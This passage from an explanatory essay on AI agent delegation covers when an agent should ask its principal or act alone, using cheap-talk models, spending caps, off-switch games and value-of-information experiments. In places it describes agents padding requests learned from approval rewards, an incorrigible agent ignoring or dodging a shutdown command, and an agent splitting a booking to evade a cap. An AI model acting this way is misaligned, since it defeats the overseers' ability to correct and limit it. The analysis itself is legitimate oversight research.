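Once the bias $\delta$ reaches 0.25, a second interval no longer fits, so the agent's messages carry no information. Delegation still beats deciding uninformed until the bias reaches about 0.289, where the loss from delegating, $\delta^2$, equals the loss from deciding uninformed, 1/12. At $\delta = 0.3$, delegating loses 0.090 and spending €5,000 without consulting anyone loses 0.083, so the team head should spend the €5,000 rather than delegate.

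In Dessein's general result, whether to delegate depends on the size of the conflict of interest relative to the principal's uncertainty, so it can make sense for one principal to delegate to an agent but not for another. If the team head already knows that the right amount lies between €4,000 and €6,000, a bias of €1,000 is half the width of that range, so $\delta$ is 0.5 rather than 0.1. If the head simply chose €5,000, the error would typically be about €580, while the agent's error would always be €1,000.

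All this assumes that the agent adjusts its messages to get its way, and it is far from obvious that an AI agent does so. Suppose the agent overestimates the budget by €1,000 and honestly reports its estimate. A team head who knows about the error can subtract €1,000 to get the right amount. Asking then takes only attention, whereas if the agent acts alone, the team head still loses $\delta^2$. But an agent can behave strategically without reasoning about the team head's response. If its developer rewarded it for outcomes that depended on people's approval, it could have learned to pad its requests.

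The comparison can also change if the agent chooses what to investigate. In the model by Deimen and Szalay (2017), an expert with authority learns which action suits them best and takes it. A decision-maker who keeps authority discounts advice based on such information. In some settings, this gives the expert a reason to gather information that is equally useful to both, and communication then does better than delegation.

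### Limits in place of questions

A principal who doesn't want to be asked about every amount can still rule some amounts out. Holmström showed in 1984 that a principal who can commit to a rule does best by setting a permitted range, as Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013) recount in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, found that the best permitted set in the uniform case is a single interval. Because this agent errs only upwards, the principal only needs to set a cap.

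Under a cap of $c$, the agent spends its ideal amount $\theta+\delta$ until that reaches the cap, and exactly $c$ from then on. The principal's expected loss is

$$\delta^2(c-\delta) + \int_{c-\delta}^{1}(c-\theta)^2\,d\theta.$$

A lower cap prevents some overspending but leaves the team short when it needs a lot. The two effects balance at $c = 1-\delta$, where the loss falls to $\delta^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}\delta^3$. With $\delta = 0.1$ the cap is €9,000, and it binds whenever the right amount is above €8,000. The average of those amounts is €9,000, so the team head couldn't pick a better single figure for these cases.

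| Bias | Distinguishable messages | Loss from asking | Loss if the agent decides freely | Loss under the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| €500 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| €1,000 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| €2,000 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| €3,000 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| €5,000 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

The cap hardly matters for an agent that nearly agrees with the principal. At a bias of €3,000, it reduces the loss by 40%, making delegation the best arrangement in the table rather than worse than an uninformed guess. At €5,000, the agent always spends exactly the cap, so its knowledge makes no difference.

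This is the economic case for giving an agent a spending limit. An allowlist, which names the actions an agent may take without asking, serves the same purpose for actions that don't lie on a scale. Within the limit, the agent acts without asking because its answers would carry less information than its actions. An unsupported request to exceed the limit shouldn't persuade the team head, since the agent would like more than €9,000 whenever the right amount is above €8,000. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Delegation without Priors* that if the bias is constant and the distribution of states is well behaved, no scheme of messages or lotteries does better than an interval of permitted actions.

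The permitted range can have gaps. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) show in *Optimal delegation* that an unbroken interval is best when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. A gap can help if the agent responds too weakly to circumstances. For example, an agent might book a mid-sized room for almost any group. If the team head rules out mid-sized rooms, the agent has to choose between small and large, and its choice will depend more on the group's size.

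A single budget can also work better than several limits. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) considers an agent that sets more than one amount. Suppose an agent decides how much to spend on catering and travel, each of which could need anything up to €10,000, and it wants to spend €5,000 more than needed on each. The best separate caps would be €5,000 each, and the agent would always spend exactly that. It would also spend all of a joint €10,000 budget, but it would divide the money according to need, because it agrees with the team head about the split even though they disagree about the total. This halves the team head's expected loss. For smaller biases, the best permitted range has a more complicated shape.

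These caps depend on the principal knowing how likely each amount is. In work by He and colleagues, the principal has no idea how likely each amount is and wants to keep the worst possible loss as small as possible. If the bias is at most 0.5, no fixed range then does better than complete freedom. Any range that lets the agent respond to what it knows will let it have exactly what it wants for some amount, and the principal then loses the full $\delta^2$.

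A random rule can do better. With a bias of €5,000, the team head could fix the budget at €2,500 one time in three and otherwise allow anything from €5,000 to €10,000. This lowers the worst-case loss from 0.25 to 0.1875. The best rule lowers it to about 0.166. It always allows a default of roughly €4,080, never allows anything between that and €5,920, and sometimes also allows a range above this gap, with limits the team head draws at random. Without the gap, the agent would top up the default even when the team needed very little.

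He and colleagues suggest that something like this happens in companies, where a project either keeps its routine funding or clears a hurdle and gets far more. But for an agent with a bias of €1,000, their formula improves on complete freedom by only about 0.01%. A principal who trusts an agent that far, and doesn't know which amounts are likely, gains almost nothing from the elaborate rule. The rule is still the best one if the principal knows only an upper limit on the bias, a kind of uncertainty discussed in "Doubt about the agent's alignment".

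### The right to refuse

A right of veto lies between asking and delegating. The agent proposes an amount, and the principal can accept or refuse it but can't choose another one. Dessein found that keeping this right usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Marino (2007) disputes this in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, with a model in which the result doesn't hold.

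Much depends on what happens after a refusal, and normally no money is spent. If the agent proposes €1,500, the team head can infer that the right amount is €500. The head would then rather refuse, because spending nothing is €500 too little, while accepting is €1,000 too much. An agent that expects this has a reason to present a small need as a larger one. The veto therefore makes modest requests less informative, even though they involve the least money.

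Now suppose that the agent spends €9,000 after a refusal. If it proposes €6,000, the team head can infer that €5,000 is right, so accepting is off by €1,000 and refusing by €4,000. The same comparison favours accepting every proposal up to €9,000 and refusing every larger one, which gives the same result as the best cap. Mylovanov (2005) proves more generally that, with a well-chosen default, a veto can produce any outcome that is possible without giving the agent a reason to misreport. But the default has to leave the principal with almost no control over the agent's decisions. If team heads will accept every proposal below the limit anyway, a spending limit gives the same result without requiring them to answer.

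Sometimes the principal can't hand over the final decision, for legal or organisational reasons. Kolotilin and colleagues consider a principal who keeps the decision but rules out some of the options in advance. Their example is a university that must either give a lecturer tenure or let them go, and can't offer a pay rise or a few more years instead. This limits the university, but it makes the department's recommendation more informative because the university can no longer respond with a compromise.

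The effect can be large. At a bias of €3,000, a team head who may choose any amount learns nothing from the agent and has an expected loss of 0.083. Suppose instead that only two packages are available, at €3,400 and €6,600. The agent recommends the cheaper one if the right amount is below €2,000 and the more expensive one otherwise. The team head can choose either but always follows the recommendation, because the right amount averages €1,000 when the agent recommends the cheaper package and €6,000 when it recommends the other. The expected loss falls to 0.058, not far above the 0.054 that the best cap achieves. Both packages cost more than the team head would ideally spend after hearing the recommendation. Kolotilin and colleagues show that credibility requires this overspending in the uniform case. A biased agent may therefore make a more honest request when the approval screen offers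 two fixed options than when the principal can edit the amount.

### Requests that the reviewer can check

"Cheap talk" is a poor description of many requests that AI agents make, because the agents can attach evidence. A coding agent that wants to merge a change can attach the test output and a diff listing every line it altered. The workshop agent can attach the registrations and three quotes. A reviewer who can check the right answer doesn't need to discount the request.

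Evidence is useful even if the agent can withhold it. An agent that can prove the team needs €10,000 will do so. The team head will then take silence to mean that the team needs less, so an agent that can prove a need for €9,900 does better to prove it, and the same reasoning applies to every smaller amount. The agent therefore reveals everything, but only if the team head knows that the evidence exists. An agent that says nothing about tests may be hiding a failure, or the code may have no tests.

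In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) models a case between cheap talk and proof. The agent can misstate the right amount but is worse off for doing so, whether because of audits, the effort of falsifying records or an aversion to lying. In the uniform example, asking beats unrestricted delegation at every level of bias if a misstatement hurts the agent at least a quarter as much as an equally large error in the budget.

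Kartik's equations can be solved for a bias of €1,000 and a lying cost of a quarter. When the right amount is below about €6,200, the team head can work it out exactly from the agent's request. Above that, the agent always asks for €10,000. The expected loss is 0.0045, roughly half the loss under the best cap. But the agent still exaggerates. If the team needs €5,000, the agent asks for about €8,500, and the team head, who expects this, approves €5,000. A team head who took the request literally would overspend by about €3,500, which is worse than letting the agent decide.

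A second agent can sometimes take the place of evidence. Wolitzky describes a principal who asks two advisers and, if they disagree, picks an outcome that both of them dislike. If such an outcome exists, neither adviser gains by lying when the other tells the truth. This offers little protection against lying if the advisers are copies of one model, since they may exaggerate by the same amount and so never disagree.

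Even a reviewer who gives in easily can benefit from evidence. In *Delegation and Communication* (Arve and Honryo, 2015), the agent proves the right amount, $\theta$, and the two parties then settle on $\theta + a\delta$, where $a$ is the share of its desired increase, $\delta$, that the agent gets. The reviewer does better this way than with the best cap if $a^2$ is below $1-\tfrac{4}{3}\delta$. At a bias of €1,000, this holds as long as the agent gets less than about 93% of the increase.

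Evidence also makes it worthwhile for an agent to ask at the edge of its permitted range. An agent that can spend up to €9,000 alone, and knows that the team head will approve any amount it can prove is right, will ask only when the team needs more than €9,000. A checked request reduces the team head's loss by at most $\delta^2$ inside the range, but above the cap it reduces the loss by the square of the shortfall, which has no such limit. If a workshop occasionally needed €20,000, a strict €9,000 cap would cause 121 times as much loss each time as a €1,000 overspend.

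The best width for the range then depends on the attention cost. Suppose that overspending by €1,000 is as bad for the team head as losing €40, because the extra money buys the guests better food. A checked question inside the range is then worth up to €40, and it should replace the agent's own judgment if it costs less than that to answer. For an agent with a bias of €500, the question is worth only €10, which is the attention cost in the calendar example. At that cost, the team head gains nothing by narrowing the range and should keep questions for the larger amounts.

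A principal who is always available may find it hard to keep an agent's permitted range unchanged. Arve and Honryo show that if the agent can prove its case at any time, the range shrinks to a single amount. The agent already brings larger needs to the principal, so the cap affects only smaller ones, for which the principal prefers a lower cap. The same reasoning then applies to the new cap. This can hurt a principal whose agent gets its way in joint decisions and who would have done better to keep the original range. The less often the principal is available, the wider the range. Arve and Honryo also find that a principal with two identical agents and limited time does best to discuss everything with one and let the other act within its permitted range.

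## The agent's uncertainty about what the principal wants

The agent that padded the workshop budget knew what the team head wanted and preferred something else. An agent with no preferences can still make the wrong choice, because people rarely tell an assistant everything they want. Suppose such an agent could book a group dinner for the first evening of the workshop. It knows the price, the menu and the guest list, but the team head has never mentioned a dinner and might prefer to let everyone go home. The restaurant gives no refunds, so if the team head didn't want the dinner, a report after the booking would come too late to get the money back.

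### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this kind of choice, although its main question is when a machine would let a person switch it off. A machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to disable the switch, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. The robot in the game instead tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) points out that the model fits any decision an agent could refer to a person. For the dinner, the three options are to book it, drop the idea or ask.

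In the original off-switch game, an agent that acts without asking also disables its off switch. When an agent books the dinner and reports it, the team head can still stop whatever it does next, so failing to ask is much less serious.

Let $U$ be the value of the dinner to the team head after subtracting its price. The team head knows $U$, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it. Dropping the idea is worth 0. An agent that decides alone books the dinner if its expected value is positive, which brings $\max(E[U],0)$. If the agent asks, and the team head approves exactly when $U$ is positive, the result is $\max(U,0)$ every time. Asking therefore gains

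$$E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],0),$$

which is never negative. If the agent would otherwise have booked, the gain equals the chance that booking is a mistake, multiplied by the average loss when it is. This is the term $qL$ from the first section's inequality, with a reviewer who makes no errors and a report that repairs nothing.

When the agent's belief is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected result of asking is

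$$E[\max(U,0)] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\phi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\phi$ its density. Count in units of €100, and suppose the agent expects the dinner to be worth 1. If $\sigma$ is 2, asking brings $0.691 + 0.704 = 1.396$, a gain of about 0.40, or €40. The agent thinks there is a 31% chance that the team head would be better off without the dinner, by €128 on average. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the chance is 2.3%, the average loss is €19, and the gain from asking is 0.004, or 42 cents.

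At the €10 attention cost from the calendar example, the agent should ask in the first case and book without asking in the second, where almost any realistic attention cost would exceed the gain from asking. Asking becomes worthwhile when the standard deviation rises above about €107. If the agent expected the dinner to be worth −€100, with a standard deviation of €200, it would drop the idea unless it asked. The question would again be worth €40, because the team head might want a dinner after all.

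Asking first helps only if the team head's answer depends on $U$. If the team head approved 70% of requests without reading them, asking would bring €70 on average, while booking at once would bring €100. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a person to lightning, which can also stop the robot from acting but gives it no information about whether the action was good.

More uncertain agents gain more from asking, so a developer could encourage an agent to ask by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this, the agent had more incentive to wait but produced less value. The reduction in value was sharper when the agent had more actions to choose from.

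### From permission to information

Decision theorists call the gain from asking the *value of information*. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) explains that perfect, free information can't lower expected utility, because picking the best action for each possible state is at least as good as picking one action for all of them.

In the off-switch game, the agent can only ask for permission, but asking for information can be worth far more. Suppose the agent has money for either a dinner or a boat trip, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the team head would prefer the dinner. The preferred option is worth €100 and the other €20. Booking the dinner without asking is worth €68 on average, while asking "Dinner or boat trip?" first guarantees €100, so the answer is worth €32. But asking "May I book the dinner?" is worth nothing if the team head can only say yes or no, because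 they would say yes even if they preferred the boat trip, since a dinner is better than nothing.

The thresholds that Horvitz used for LookOut follow from the same calculation when $U$ can take only two values. LookOut's probability came from a text classifier trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar. The system then needed a value for each of four outcomes, in which it acted or did nothing and the user did or didn't want the service. Suppose the team head wants the dinner with probability $p$. Let a wanted dinner be worth $B$ and an unwanted one lose $L$, and let a question cost $c$. The expected values are

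$$V_{\text{act}} = pB - (1-p)L, \qquad V_{\text{ask}} = pB - c, \qquad V_{\text{nothing}} = 0,$$

and asking is best when

$$\frac{c}{B} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

With $B = 200$, $L = 100$ and $c = 10$, the agent should drop the idea if the probability that the principal wants the dinner is below 5%, ask if it is between 5% and 90%, and book if it is above 90%. If the agent couldn't ask, it should book above about 33%. If asking cost €40, the range in which it should ask would narrow to between 20% and 60%, and above about €67 asking would never be the best choice. With the cost of asking back at €10, raising the loss from an unwanted dinner to €1,000 moves only the upper threshold, to 99%, so an agent that is 95% sure of what its principal wants still has good reason to ask.

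Sometimes the agent can do less instead of asking. When LookOut couldn't tell which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar to the right week and let the user choose the day. Similarly, the agent might reserve a table if it finds a restaurant that allows free cancellation.

### Language models that count the cost

LookOut had to guess at only one goal. A language-model agent might face thousands of possible preferences, so recent methods have the model propose some, assign them probabilities and predict how the user might answer various questions. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the agent considers several questions, each with a fixed set of answers. For each answer, the model re-estimates the probabilities and works out how good its best action would then be. The agent asks the question with the highest expected gain if that gain exceeds the penalty for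 asking, and repeats the process until no question is worth asking.

Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both older models, on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. They compared the method with asking a fixed number of questions, asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold, letting the model judge for itself, and asking nothing. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives separately for each condition. The table gives Gemini's scores on a mixture of animal guessing and medical diagnosis, where a correct answer earned 1 for an animal and 10 for a diagnosis.

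| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Its score | Score with value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

The changing alternatives show why a single confidence threshold works badly. A threshold that suits questions that are easy to answer leads to too many questions when answering is more burdensome, and it treats misidentifying an animal as no less serious than misdiagnosing a disease. The last row also shows a weakness in the method, which could have scored 0 by asking nothing. It asked anyway, so it must have overestimated the value of the answers. The models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diseases.

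*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* tests a similar method, called REVOIR, on simulated cooking tasks. The users have unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask good questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It satisfied around six percentage points more than a version that always asked, but only when it had examples of other users' preferences to learn from. Without those examples, the two satisfied about the same share, though REVOIR asked one question for every eleven the other version asked.

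Its designers also tried replacing the value of information with how much uncertainty an answer would remove. With GPT-5.4-mini on ambiguous factual questions, this was about as accurate but took 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. Some uncertain facts about a user are irrelevant, such as the team head's favourite wine if the restaurant serves only beer.

REVOIR can also choose to act and wait for a correction. It then compares the value of asking with

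$$V_{\text{act}} = R + E[\text{value of acting again after a correction} - \text{cost of the correction}],$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and the combined number of questions and corrections fell as well. With every other method that number rose. A wrong answer in a chat does little harm before the user corrects it, so this is close to the best possible case for acting first. The non-refundable dinner is close to the worst.

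Models left to reason for themselves did not make this comparison well. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above low, and its answers didn't consistently improve. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to refine an answer to one reading of the request.

In all these experiments, the researchers set the penalty for asking a question themselves, either as a fixed amount or according to the question's length. The experiments also mostly don't establish when in a task the agent should ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that several such frameworks, including Dong and colleagues' and one by Suri and colleagues for agents that call tools, predict that the value of a question depends on its timing but don't measure the effect. The prediction seems plausible for the dinner, since an answer is less useful once the agent has planned the evening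 around the dinner.

### Mistaken answers and costly messages

So far the team head has always answered correctly. Wängberg and colleagues allow any pattern of mistakes and show that the agent's choice then depends on just five numbers. These are the chance $p^+$ that the action is good, its average values $e^+$ when good and $e^-$ when bad, and the chances $r^+$ and $r^-$ that the person answers correctly in each case. Asking is better than acting when

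$$(1-p^+)\,r^-\,|e^-| > p^+(1-r^+)\,e^+.$$

The first section's inequality applies here too, leaving out the attention a question takes and any repair a report allows. Suppose the team head gives the wrong answer about the dinner 10% of the time, regardless of what the dinner is worth. With the standard deviation of €200, asking prevents an average loss of €35.60 but loses an average of €14 because the team head refuses some good dinners. The question is therefore worth about €22, compared with €40 if the answers were always right. At an error rate of 22%, it is worth nothing. With the standard deviation of €50, a question does more harm than good if the team head is wrong more than 0.4% of the time, even if it takes no attention.

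The kind of mistake matters as well as the rate. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, people err mainly when little is at stake. They approve an action with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person. With $\beta$ at €50, the team head approves a dinner worth €50 about 73% of the time and one worth €200 about 98% of the time. Under the wider belief, this team head is wrong in 11.5% of cases, but asking is still worth €33. If the same share of mistakes fell equally on large and small decisions, it would be worth only €19.

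For normal beliefs, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues separate the gain from asking into two parts:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $C$ is the event that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The second term is what the agent would lose if people overruled it at random. The first term offsets this loss, and it grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how strongly approval responds to the action's worth. With a perfect team head and the wider belief, the two terms are 0.704 and 0.309, which gives the 0.40 from before. The paper's example at the other extreme is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler's judgment is poor.

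Attention costs also change the game. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the person first tells the agent some of their preferences, such as which of two amounts of butter they prefer in a risotto. The agent uses these to estimate how much the person would like a new recipe. It can then use the new recipe, keep the old one or refer the choice back to the person, which takes one more message.

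If sending messages carries no penalty and the person is perfectly rational, an agent that is certain of the person's tastes does equally well whether or not it asks. If there is any penalty, however small, that agent never asks. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations with no message penalty and a person who made mistakes. An agent that kept only its single best estimate of the person's tastes never referred a decision back, while three agents that kept a rough probability distribution over those tastes sometimes did.

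Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep the off switch should not penalise messages. That seems right for a decision to shut down a dangerous machine, but it is poor advice for dinners, because an agent that placed no value on the team head's attention would interrupt for a gain of 42 cents. How much an interruption burdens someone also depends on how many other questions are waiting for them.

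### When the person knows less than the agent

The team head in these examples knows everything relevant to $U$. In practice, the agent may know the price and the menu, while only the team head knows that half the team dislikes seafood. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that in such cases an agent should sometimes act without asking, even if it shares the person's aims, the person is rational and questions are free.

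The main example is a user who wants to delete some files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The agent has code written for one of the two versions, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| User's system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
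|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the agent always asks "May I run the code?" The request doesn't tell users whether the code is legacy or modern. A user on version 1.0 refuses, because legacy code would be worth 3 to them and modern code −5, which gives a negative average. A user on version 2.0 approves, and the expected value is 1. If the agent instead runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code, the expected value rises to 1.75. Legacy code can't do much damage, and users on version 1.0, who benefit most from it, would refuse it if the agent simply asked.

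The problem arises partly because the agent's request leaves out what the agent knows. If the agent asked "May I run this code, which is written for version 2.0?", the user could approve exactly the right combinations, and the expected value would be 2. Asking about legacy code as well would then be worthwhile as long as asking reduced the value by less than 0.5. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, there is an optimal policy in which it always defers. An agent that already knows everything the person knows never needs to ask.

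Between these extremes, the agent should sometimes ask less when the user knows more. A second version of the game has three operating systems and two new types of code. When users can't distinguish version 1.0 from 1.1, the agent does best by asking about both types. Once they can, a user on 1.1 has a reason to approve one type, worth 3, but not the other, worth −2. The user can't tell from a bare request which type it concerns, so the agent should now ask about the first and run the second without asking. The expected value rises from 1 to 1.33.

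Limited communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one message to the agent's vocabulary changes it from always asking to almost never asking. The payoff doesn't fall if both sides play optimally and the user understands what the agent's decision to ask implies. A user who ignores that implication can end up worse off with more information. It makes sense for an approval screen to show whatever the agent knows that could change the user's answer.

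### An agent that is confidently wrong

The agent calculates the value of a question from its own beliefs, so a mistaken agent, which most needs correcting, may also be the least likely to ask. Suppose the right standard deviation for the dinner is €200 but the agent has settled on €50. It will estimate the value of asking at 42 cents and book the dinner, and the team head will lose the €40 benefit of asking.

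Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that in the off-switch game and related models, where an agent learns a person's values from what the person does, a programming error can lead the agent to ignore the person's advice. In Carey's example, an agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the person knows which. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the agent values the risky action at 2 or 54. The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, because it values that action above 1 in both cases. This loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, when the most any game can yield is 2.

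Giving the person an off switch doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it. The faulty agent learns something from a command to stop about which case it is in, but it calculates that continuing is better in either case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' result doesn't cover this agent because it assumes a robot that knows how to interpret the person's choice.

One reply is that the agent should allow for errors in its own model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. Suppose the agent that settled on €50 thinks there is a 10% chance that €200 is right. Asking about the dinner is then worth about €4.30, still less than the €10 it costs. But when an action could lose €1,000, even a 2% chance that the agent has misunderstood makes asking worth at least €20, if the answer is sure to be correct. An agent that allows for a small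 chance of error will therefore ask about serious actions without asking many questions about small ones.

Carey answers that the agent would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and a programmer who has made one mistake may well have also failed to give the agent the uncertainty that would reveal it. *Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, gives conditions under which a value-learning agent does shut down when it is certain that a vigilant person would ask it to. These conditions are demanding. For example, the agent must know everything the person has observed, and the person must never request an unnecessary shutdown.

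The alternative is a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the agent's estimates. When Carey's agent has to obey a shutdown command, the person can recommend the safe action and then shut the agent down if it does something else. The expected value is 0.9, because the agent works properly nine times in ten and does no harm otherwise. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more general reason not to rely on the agent's calculation alone. It proves that no single reward function can meet all five of the standard criteria for an agent that accepts correction, across a class of problems in which the agent can also tamper with its rewards.

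For the workshop, the rule might be that the agent always asks before making a non-refundable booking above €500, however sure it is. The team head would have to answer some unnecessary questions, but would have a chance to catch an expensive mistake even when the agent was confident. The rule has to be hard to get around. In another version of Carey's game, the faulty agent must obey the shutdown command but can avoid the place where the person is able to give it, and the expected value becomes negative again. Even an agent with no aims of its own could do much the same if it wrongly believed the team head wanted a €900 dinner and split the cost into two bookings of €450.

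## The cost of a question and what approval catches

In the calendar example, every question has an attention cost of €10. A fixed figure is good enough for one agent and one person. But a person who runs a dozen agents can answer only one of them at a time, so each question also delays the others. A permission question is worth asking only if the person who answers would notice a mistake. The example assumed that the team head catches 80% of mistakes. In a recent test with more than a thousand people, participants caught about 14%.

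### Several agents and one person

Wang and colleagues model agents that share one person's attention. Suppose the team head has given the workshop's catering, travel and printing to three agents. Each lacks one fact, such as how much the team may spend per guest, and has other work that doesn't depend on it. In each period, an agent can either search old records for the fact or do its other work. It can also send the team head a question, which takes none of the agent's time. The team head is free in each period with probability $a$ and, when free, answers at most one question. An agent waiting for an answer can keep searching, and it withdraws its question if it finds the fact first.

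Each period a task is unfinished costs $w$, and each search costs $m$. A question costs $\kappa$ when it interrupts the team head and a further $\eta$ if the team head answers it, so a question the agent withdraws before it is answered costs only $\kappa$.

The fact may not be in the records at all. Let $p$ be the chance that it is, and $r$ the chance that a single search finds it if so. After $k$ failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

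$$h(k) = \frac{p\,r\,(1-r)^k}{1-p+p(1-r)^k}.$$

The numerator is the chance that the fact is there, $k$ searches miss it and the next one finds it. The denominator is the chance of $k$ failures, whether or not the fact is there. With $p = 0.6$ and $r = 0.5$, the first search succeeds 30% of the time. The chance that the next search succeeds falls to 21%, 14%, 8% and 4% after one, two, three and four failures.

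An agent that has finished its other work can only search or wait. If its question is already pending and the team head is busy, another search is worthwhile when

$$h(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > m,$$

because a success saves the team head an answer and the task an average wait of $1/a$ periods. With $w = \eta = 1$, $a = 0.5$ and $m = 0.1$, a success saves 3, so the agent should keep searching until it has failed five times. Before the agent has asked, a success also saves the interruption, so the right moment to ask depends on $\kappa$. The agent should ask at once if $\kappa$ is at most 1.5, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

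Wang and colleagues show that having other useful work can be a reason for an agent to ask the team head sooner. Suppose the fact is in the records half the time, one search settles whether it is there, and $\kappa$ is 1 while the other costs stay the same. The expected total costs are then as follows.

| Agent's other work | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

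An agent with work left can do it while the team head answers, whereas searching would use up that time. The saving here is tiny, and the team head has to answer 75% of the time instead of 50%. When agents could search repeatedly, an extra period of work also raised the expected number of answers under the best policy in at least 88% of the settings that Wang and colleagues examined. An agent that rarely asks isn't necessarily making good use of the person's attention.

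The result depends on the agent being able to search after asking. If asking meant giving up the search, the agent in the second row would search first. An interface that makes the agent stop and wait for an answer therefore gives it a reason to delay asking.

When several questions are waiting, the team head must choose which to answer first. Wang and colleagues prove that if each agent scores its own question, based on how urgent its task is and how likely it is to find the answer alone, no scoring rule always gives the highest score to the right question. In their example, the team head is always free and the agents have no other work.

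| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that a search finds the fact |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the total cost is 6.10 when A is answered first and 6.135 when B is, so A should go first. If C is waiting too, the total is 7.65 with A first and 7.36 with B first, so B should go first. If the person answers B first, A will probably find its own answer, and only C will still need one. If the person answers A first, B's search will probably fail, and both B and C will still need answers. A score based on each task alone would rank A and B the same way in both cases, so it can't give the better order in both.

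Wang and colleagues' own policy adds the loss from each task alone to the extra loss from each pair of tasks that share the person. For two agents that can only wait, the extra loss is the smaller of their per-period delay losses divided by $a$, the fraction of time the person is free. If ten such agents are waiting, each agent's delay loss is 1 per period and the person is free half the time, an eleventh question adds 20 in waiting losses on top of its own. Overload gave employees more initiative in Aghion and Tirole's model, but here it only increases the loss from each question.

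In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the policies exceeded the lowest possible cost by these averages:

| Policy | Average excess cost |
|---|---|
| Price each pair of tasks | 0.07% |
| Each agent weighs searching against asking, ignoring the others | 1.24% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from simply weighing whether to search or ask. Coordinating the agents adds little when there are four, but matters more as their number grows. With 48 tasks, assigning a cost to each pair resulted in a 12.1% lower cost than letting every agent ignore the others.

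Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-6.1 Sol agents on purchasing tasks, with a script playing the person. When searches were expensive and the person was free a quarter of the time, coordination saved 11.2% on average, although the saving varied widely across only ten sets of tasks. It saved nothing when the person was always free. In all this work, every answer is correct and an agent never acts on a guess that it could correct later, so the model fits information questions better than permission questions.

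### Early and late questions

The model also assumes that the agent can do useful work without the missing fact. That is plausible if the agent lacks the guest list, but much less so if it doesn't know what the workshop is for. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measures the difference. The researchers removed one piece of information from each task's instructions and supplied it after a set percentage of the steps that a fully informed agent needed. The table gives the share of short tool-using tasks in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

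| Missing information | Never supplied | Supplied at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, such as what to produce | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, such as which data to use | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |

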